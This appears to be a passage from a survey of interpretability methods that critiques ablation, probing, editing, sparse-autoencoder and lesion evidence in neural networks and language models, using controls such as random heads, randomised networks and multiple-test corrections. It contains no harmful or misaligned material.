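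Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run. They think editing shows where a change can override that information, which may be possible in many layers. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. They prove that for any patch along a direction in an MLP, some ROME-style edit gives the same output at that token. An edit can therefore work through a dormant direction, in a layer that does not store the fact. Replacing their factual recall patches with the matching edits barely changed the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues' objection to training on a single pair of facts is weaker here, because such an edit is meant to change a single fact.

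Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that even a comparison with random heads can mislead. An earlier method makes the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by choosing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then shifting their outputs towards the average for true answers. The chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16 heads shifted by the same method (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method computes the shifts from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so the random heads may have done worse because their shifts were poor.

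They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but edits to the random sets were often just as good. Without that comparison, the result for the chosen heads would usually count as excellent evidence that they control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the whole-model result on their own, though none of the five separated true from false answers well. The originally chosen heads kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions. A successful edit shows that a component can be used to change a behaviour, but not that the intact network produces the behaviour there.

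Localisation may still help with editing if it identifies the right mechanism. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the parts of a model that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it for the answer. It reports that causal tracing and a related method mostly select the later parts, and argues that edits there are less robust than edits to the lookup parts.

How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had faded. Two other localisation methods, one of which ablated MLPs,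 agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream was not specific to tracing. The study chose its editing layers by testing edits directly at different layers and token positions.

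## Correlation, chance and networks with no mechanism

Most networks have too many components to ablate them all, so researchers often start with those whose activity tracks the feature under study. But a network may not use a component that tracks a feature, and a search through many components will turn up some that seem to matter only by chance. Some methods find convincing structure in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

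### Selective units

Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the units of an image classifier that respond mainly to one class are the ones that matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they scored each unit by its selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss rose.

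A unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to the damage from ablating it. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, though they measured selectivity for whole classes and not for simpler features such as textures.

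Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides large losses in individual classes. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest loss in any class tended to be greater for more selective units.

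The largest accuracy loss among 365 classes will look large partly by luck, since each class had only 200 test images. Two checks address this. Ablating random directions in the same layer produced smaller worst-class losses than ablating single units. A simple classifier was also trained to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its ablation would hurt most. On two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. So selectivity predicts which class depends on a unit, but not the effect on overall accuracy.

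How closely a component tracks a feature may not predict whether ablating it does damage. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and some of its heads attend to pairs of genes in a way that matches known gene regulation. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), ablating up to 50 of the best-matching heads caused no significant loss of performance, while ablating random heads did.

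### Removing what a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the property is decodable, which is the second rung on Huang's ladder. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether the network uses the property by deleting it from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes.

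Their deletion method trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They applied it to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The intact model scored 94%, which is high because it could see the word it had to predict in this test. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

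| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
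| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet deleting that information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (about 0.09) with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to establish much, so the phrase results are the better evidence. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would leave them present but unused in the final layer.

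The first row shows a weakness, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors destroys the model almost as thoroughly as removing the grammatical ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with the original deletion method and two gentler ones. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. LEACE also needs about one direction per label, and provably removes everything a linear probe could use. In these repeated tests, each of the gentler methods removed 41 directions for grammatical relations, while the original method removed 779. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after the property is removed, then its accuracy after the same number of random directions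 is removed.

| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so that method gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The gentler methods did give such evidence, but the effect was far smaller. Deleting grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the 2020 study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step, which restored accuracy to almost 97% after the gentler deletions. This suggests that those deletions had removed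 little besides the property. All three methods delete only what a linear probe can read, so a property that survives in some non-linear form could still influence the model.

### Seven false hits among 144 heads

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a task that none of them affects produces about seven false hits at p < 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is 0.95^144, or about 0.06%.

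The problem remains when some heads do matter. If ten heads have real effects and the test detects all of them, 5% of the other 134 will still pass by chance, adding about 6.7 false hits. Roughly 40% of the reported heads would then be false, and nothing in the list would distinguish them from the real ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a head must reach p < 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false hit below 5%, but it misses many moderate effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among the reported heads. It compares the tenth-smallest p-value, for example, with 10 × 0.05 / 144 = 0.0035. If that p-value is at or below this limit, the ten heads with the smallest p-values all pass.

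Corrections also affect how many controls a study needs. A comparison with 1,000 random draws can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so no single head could pass the Bonferroni threshold, which requires at least 2,879 draws. Testing one chosen set of heads, as Huang did, avoids this problem because it needs only one test.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Choosing the heads with the largest effects inflates those effects if the researcher measures them on the same prompts used to choose the heads. Suppose two heads each have a true effect of 0.10 nats, but luck in the choice of prompts gives measurements of 0.15 and 0.05. A researcher who keeps the head with the larger measurement reports 0.15, and new prompts will probably give a smaller figure.

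With 144 heads, the inflation from selecting the largest measurements can produce an apparent effect even when no head matters. Suppose each measured effect is random noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest measurements will average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, or 0.11 nats. On new prompts, the same five heads will average about zero.

A comparison with random heads doesn't catch this error if it uses the same prompts that were used to choose the heads. The five heads with the largest effects on those prompts have the highest average of any set of five, so no random set can exceed them, even when all the effects are noise. The p-value will be the lowest the number of draws allows, which looks like very strong evidence. Huang therefore measured the chosen heads on held-out prompts before comparing them with the controls.

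Some studies separate the data further. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for claims about how networks work, describes a search that ranked 784 heads by how they attend, then mean-ablated only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts. The search kept eight heads and tested them on 256 further prompts against control heads from the same layers. The controls were chosen by their attention and output size, not their ablation effects, so the choice could not favour heads whose ablation happened to do little harm. On the new prompts, ablating the eight heads did much more damage than ablating the controls.

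### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests.

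*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) begins with this case and argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights, which has no knowledge of English, and compared the activations with whether each review was positive or negative. Many of the correlations had p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

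A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't due to chance. A network with random weights scrambles its input but does not erase it, so the activations still depend on whether a review contains "awful" or "wonderful". A probe trained on labelled reviews can pick up that difference, even though the network never learned to tell good reviews from bad.

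The paper separates four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected tests | Seven of 144 heads pass by chance |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No small circuit reproduces the behaviour |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both match the full model |
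| Mismatch between measure and claim | The number measured does not answer the question | A probe's accuracy supports a claim about what the network uses |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error. For much of the fourth kind, the paper recommends a test against randomised networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates:

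p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p = 4 / 101 = 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / 21 = 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Three experiments compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 random copies. Probes for sentiment in BERT did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but at no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. Probes for part of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.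 By the last layers, the trained network was clearly ahead.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. For example, the word "the" is nearly always an article, so anything that preserves the word's identity also preserves its part of speech. The test measures what training added, which is usually what claims about learned mechanisms concern. Other controls are narrower, such as randomising a single block to test whether a result depends on what that block learned, or shuffling the labels to test whether the probe can fit arbitrary labels.

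For a circuit, the paper suggests using faithfulness as the score. A random network can't do the task, so its circuit would only have to reproduce meaningless output. If the search finds equally small and faithful circuits in random networks, a high score is weak evidence about the trained network. The test does not rule out every false claim, because a circuit can score higher than those from the random copies and still be one of several that fit the trained network equally well.

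### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions that match human concepts, which they can then ablate or steer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features depend on the network having learned anything.

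They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model write a short description of each of 100 features per autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by how well a language model could use them to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate the feature. Features from the trained and random versions scored about the same in the larger models, but those from the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, they replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, so the method does not find features in everything.

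Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores in random models. Text may already be a mixture of many rare features, which random layers preserve, or random layers may add this kind of structure. They show in toy models that both explanations are plausible but do not decide between them.

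Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed its dictionary at random directions, another let the directions move only slightly from a random start, and a third fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These versions scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on the clarity of their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on matching single features to known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did equally well on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit with a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model uses.

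Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Four designs each explained 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that occurred most often, so an ablation that uses one of these autoencoders could miss a rare feature entirely.

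### One behaviour, many explanations

Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data and perfect controls. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B. The output is 1 if either part is 1, so the behaviour is overdetermined.

There are three circuits that reproduce the behaviour perfectly when the researcher sets everything outside them to zero: A alone, B alone, and both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the matter, since A and B are equally small. The researcher can separate them by forcing one part to 1 while X is 0 and checking what each circuit predicts:

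| Intervention when X = 0 | Real network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts is right every time. This works because the network is tiny and the researcher knows which interventions to try. In a large network, finding interventions that distinguish the candidate circuits is an unsolved problem.

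In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit some very small networks. One network uses two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, about 45,500 in all.

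They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each placement with interchange intervention accuracy, the score that distributed alignment search uses. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 different placements that fitted perfectly, and each algorithm had at least one.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In another of their XOR networks, the formulas that fitted included "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These two can use the same two neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high value counts as true or false. Other differences are real, since the step "A or B" could be located in either of two neurons.

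As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

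These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger networks should explain why. Evidence from Pythia models suggests that it persists but can be less serious than the counts imply. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task, using words of different frequency and repeating each search three times. The circuits had different connections, but these differences don't seem to mean that the models handle rare and common words differently. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections that most word groups shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use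 two separate rules, so they could have found one here.

Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. In their reading of the dispute over DAS, Makelov and colleagues wanted a direction that represents the real mechanism, while Wu and colleagues could defend one that predicts and changes behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view but points out that a useful-looking explanation can come from a method that works equally well on random networks. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than picking one.

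Someone who has found only circuit A in the two-part network can correctly predict the network's output for every input. But ablating A will not switch the behaviour off, because circuit B still provides the answer.

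## Damage that impairs one task and spares another

A part of a network may not be specialised for an ability even if ablating it ruins that ability and leaves the others intact. The practice of inferring specialisation from this pattern comes from the study of brain injury, and researchers have since tested it on simulated networks and on a computer chip whose design they knew.

### Single and double dissociation

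Bullinaria's 2005 chapter on simulated brain damage, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defines a single dissociation as a patient performing very much better on one task than on another. This is weak evidence for specialised parts, because the failed task may just be harder. If an injury leaves someone able to add but not to multiply, the brain may have a single system for arithmetic that can now manage only easy problems.

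In a double dissociation, two patients have opposite patterns of impairment. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber wrote about this kind of evidence in 1955, and it became a foundation of the study of brain injury. Bullinaria gives an example from reading. A patient known as KT could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47% of irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. One task being harder than the other can't explain both patterns, since each patient could do what the other could not. Some psychologists concluded that the brain has separate parts for applying spelling rules and for looking up whole words.

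Two patients can also show opposite patterns after different amounts of damage to a single system. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same resource, but task 1 suffers from slight damage while task 2 holds up for longer and then collapses:

| Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| 70% (patient A) | 50% | 90% |
| 30% (patient B) | 40% | 10% |

Patient A does better on task 2 than on task 1, and patient B does the reverse, even though both tasks depend on a single resource. Psychologists call this a resource artefact. The sign is that patient A outperforms patient B on both tasks. In an ablation study, the equivalent check is whether the ablation that most impairs one task differs from the one that most impairs the other.

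Passing that check still doesn't prove that there are separate parts. Bullinaria cites a list of other systems that can produce double dissociations, including maps in which neighbouring cells handle similar inputs. For example, if a strip of cells responds to low notes at one end and high notes at the other, damage to either end impairs the notes handled there, even though no boundary divides the strip into a low-note part and a high-note part.

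### Lesions in early neural networks

In 1978, C. C. Wood removed units from a small simulated network that stored associations between patterns. This was one of several early experiments that seemed to produce double dissociations in networks with no separate parts. According to Bullinaria, this happened mostly because the networks were so small that individual neurons could act as modules.

Suppose three units share two tasks. By chance, unit 1 supplies 80% of the signal for task 1 and 10% for task 2, unit 3 does the reverse, and unit 2 supplies 10% for each. Removing unit 1 ruins task 1, and removing unit 3 ruins task 2. If 3,000 units shared the work and each supplied a tiny fraction, removing a random third would take away about a third of the signal for each task.

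John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that, without such small-scale artefacts, a network with no separate parts can produce only single dissociations. In their account, when a network learns to pronounce "dint", the changes to its weights also help with "tint", because the two words follow the same rule. Learning "pint" makes "tint" slightly worse, and learning "comb" hardly affects it. Regular words therefore reinforce one another, so the network learns them sooner and loses them only after more damage. Random damage impairs irregular words first, as in KT, even though the network has no separate part for spelling rules, but it does not produce WB's pattern.

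Other simulations seemed to contradict this. Virginia Marchman had found that irregular past tenses survived damage better than regular ones. Bullinaria attributes her result to frequency, since a common irregular verb gets more training than a rare regular one. The chapter also reports that damage spread across a network with no separate parts can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. A researcher who compared only regular with irregular words might not notice that frequency was responsible.

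David Plaut published a more direct challenge in 1995, using a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Some lesions impaired its reading of abstract words more and others impaired its reading of concrete words more, although no part of the network was dedicated to either. Bullinaria considers this disagreement mostly a matter of terminology. Damage to two parts of a network can have different effects because the parts play different roles, even if neither is a module for a task. In that case, a double dissociation shows that the lesions damaged different things, but the researcher still has to find out what they were.

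### One transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Engineers had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate the chip running real games. Because the simulation gives perfect measurements, any wrong conclusion must come from the method of reasoning.

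Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 blocked all three games. The other 385 each blocked one or two games. Some blocked only one, which might suggest that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this reading grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. If only Donkey Kong performs a sum that needs this carry while starting up, removing the transistor blocks only Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need the same transistor, and so might a later stage of Space Invaders, which the experiment didn't reach because it simulated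 only the start of each game.

The error comes from treating a game as a single function, when each game uses many operations and shares most of them with the other two. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. Measuring activity had a similar weakness. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting the brightness.

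Removing larger parts can support a more accurate conclusion. In the allegory *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few with display problems. All of these have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the whole graphics chip might separate broad functions, though they don't regard this as understanding.

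### Neurons for a language

Multilingual language models are a good place to look for specialised parts because researchers can give a model similar tests in several languages. One established method, LAPE, selects the neurons whose outputs are positive mainly in one language. This selection relies on correlation, so researchers then ablate the neurons to see whether the model loses its ability in that language.

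Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, did this in LLaMA2-7B with English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They compared neurons selected by LAPE, neurons selected by their own method, which uses estimated contribution to the output, and the same number of random neurons. They set each group to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. The table shows how many percentage points the score fell in the language the neurons were supposed to serve.

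| Language | LAPE neurons | Random neurons | CRANE neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Vietnamese | −1.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 |

Removing the LAPE neurons did less harm than removing random ones in all three languages, and the Vietnamese score rose slightly. The CRANE neurons for English and Vietnamese clearly mattered, but removing the Chinese ones harmed Chinese less than removing random neurons did. It also harmed Chinese less than it harmed English or Vietnamese.

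Even in the strongest result, the damage was only partly selective. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%, about what guessing among four answers would give. The English score also fell by 10.6 points and the Chinese score by 6.5. The model lost its whole advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, about half of it in English and two-thirds in Chinese. These results support no more than Le and Li's description of the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

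*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons whose whole range of outputs, including negative ones, differs between languages. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, among other models, on seven languages. To ablate a neuron for one language, the researchers replaced its activation with its average activation across the other six. They measured how much the model's loss per token rose on ordinary text.

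The method selects neurons because their average activations differ between languages. Replacing one language's average with another's therefore shifts the activation a lot, and the damage might come from the size of that shift. To control for this, the researchers chose random neurons in the same layers and shifted each by the same number of standard deviations as its selected counterpart (between 1.6 and 2.2, depending on the language).

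| Average rise in loss, Llama-3.1-8B (nats) | On the intended language | On the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random neurons, moved equally far | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Moving random neurons did about 1% as much damage to the intended language (0.010 versus 1.395 in SmolLM3), and it harmed every language equally. The distance the neurons were moved therefore can't explain the effect by itself. This control is looser than the size-matched null used on MambaVision, though, because moving neurons by the same number of standard deviations can change the residual stream by different amounts. A random neuron that varies little, or has small output weights, changes the stream less. The random moves are also less likely to reinforce one another.

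#### English neurons that zero ablation missed

Whether English seemed to have its own neurons depended on the value used to replace their outputs. The study found 188 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting their outputs to zero raised the loss on English text by only 0.011 nats, while setting them to their average for other languages raised it by 1.466. The outputs averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages, so zero was close to their normal value on English. A researcher who used only zero ablation would have concluded that these neurons don't matter for English. The contrast was proportionally smaller for the Spanish neurons, where the loss rose by 0.165 nats under zero ablation and 1.843 under the average.

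The larger figures also need careful interpretation, because an average taken from other languages can give the model false information about its input. In a separate test, the researchers set the neurons for English to their average over other languages and the neurons for a second language to their average over that language. The model then often continued English text in the second language. The neurons may therefore signal which language is in use, and the loss may rise partly because the model predicts words from the wrong language.

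The damage impaired understanding less than word prediction. On a reading test in Llama-3.1-8B, changing a language's neurons lowered average accuracy in that language by 4.9 points, from 47.0% to 42.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept over three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy in the other languages didn't change.

The method also assigned some neurons to more than one language. It assigned only 27 to Chinese alone, and changing them had almost no effect. It assigned another 232 to both Chinese and Japanese, and changing those raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. These neurons may respond to the script, since both languages use Chinese characters. A researcher who tested only neurons assigned to a single language might have concluded that the model had no specialised neurons for Chinese.

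### When everything fails at once

Removing a set of neurons can do far more damage than removing a random set, even if the neurons aren't specialised for anything. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are strongly active on four kinds of prompt: general knowledge, mathematics, programming and questions in several languages. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 90 such neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced the model's score to zero on all four kinds of test.

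| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 selected neurons removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 random neurons removed | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |

Only the other tests rule out the interpretation that these are "mathematics neurons". Ablating them cut accuracy on the mathematics test from 49.6% to zero, while ablating random neurons cut it by one point, which would look like strong evidence for that interpretation if no other test had been run. Ji and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations with their average over a response, and the model still failed completely, so these neurons differ from the massive activations in LLaMA2, which work as fixed offsets.

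Random ablation can also produce an apparent single dissociation. When Ji and colleagues removed 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the main mathematics test fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. The other scores barely changed, and the score on multilingual school mathematics rose slightly. Because the neurons were chosen at random, this pattern is not good evidence that they are specialized for advanced mathematics. The main test may be more fragile because it needs longer solutions, which give an error more chances to spread.

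General failure is also the main difficulty for *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They used the internal activations of six language models to predict brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French inside a scanner. When they set to zero the 1% of weights that mattered most across all three languages, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60.32%. They took this as evidence of a core shared by the models and the brain.

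But the lesion almost destroyed the models' ability to process language. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Activations from a model that can no longer process text may predict the brain badly regardless of which weights were removed, so the result can't show that these weights carried something especially brain-like. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this confound. They also removed random weights, which worsened the predictions less, and found that the predictions worsened most in brain areas that process language. They accept that neither check fully resolves the confound. Removing an equal number of random weights controls for the size of the lesion but not for the loss of language ability.

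They propose two further experiments. One would remove different amounts of the core to see whether brain prediction and general ability decline together. The other would compare lesions that remove different weights but raise perplexity equally. If the core lesion still harmed brain prediction more, general failure could not explain the difference. Gong and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared the name movers with random heads that did similar damage.

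The language-specific lesions are better evidence because the models still worked after them. In an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing weights selected for one language worsened the model's predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of that language. The effects were smaller than those of the core lesion, and the English and French lesions each affected both groups of listeners. The results support a difference of degree between languages rather than a separate system for each.

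### Four kinds of thinking in one network

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make the broadest of these claims. Brain scans suggest that people use different networks of brain regions for language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues argue that language models develop the same division without anyone designing it.

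They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from the four domains. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scored highly only if it reacted to the change in the prompt and influenced the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

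These neurons were selected on one task and ablated on a different one, using replacement values from the other prompt in the second task's pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. These comparisons control for general failure better than ablating random neurons would, because every set consists of neurons that matter a great deal for some task.

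The results also pass the check for a resource artefact. Language tasks lost 20.4% when Han and colleagues ablated language neurons and 0.4% when they ablated neurons from the other domains. The corresponding losses were 32.0% and 1.9% for formal reasoning, and 16.0% and 4.2% for physical reasoning. Social reasoning lost 7.9% and 3.7%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.146).

#### Three replacements

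Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Each cell below gives the loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, then the loss on tasks in the other three domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Value from the paired prompt | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6% / 0.4% | 6.2% / 0.6% | 8.5% / 0.7% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9% / 2.7% | 8.0% / 0.6% | 6.2% / 0.7% |
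| Physical reasoning | 14.9% / 3.6% | 1.8% / 0.6% | 3.7% / 0.6% |
| Social reasoning | 5.6% / 1.5% | 1.9% / 0.6% | 1.5% / 0.6% |

Ablating each set of neurons did more damage within its own domain under all three methods, so the selectivity doesn't depend on the replacement value. The effect was largest with values from the paired prompt, which can push the model toward the wrong answer. Mean-ablating the physical reasoning neurons reduced performance on other physical tasks by only 1.8%. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's physical reasoning takes place in those neurons, although other neurons might have compensated.

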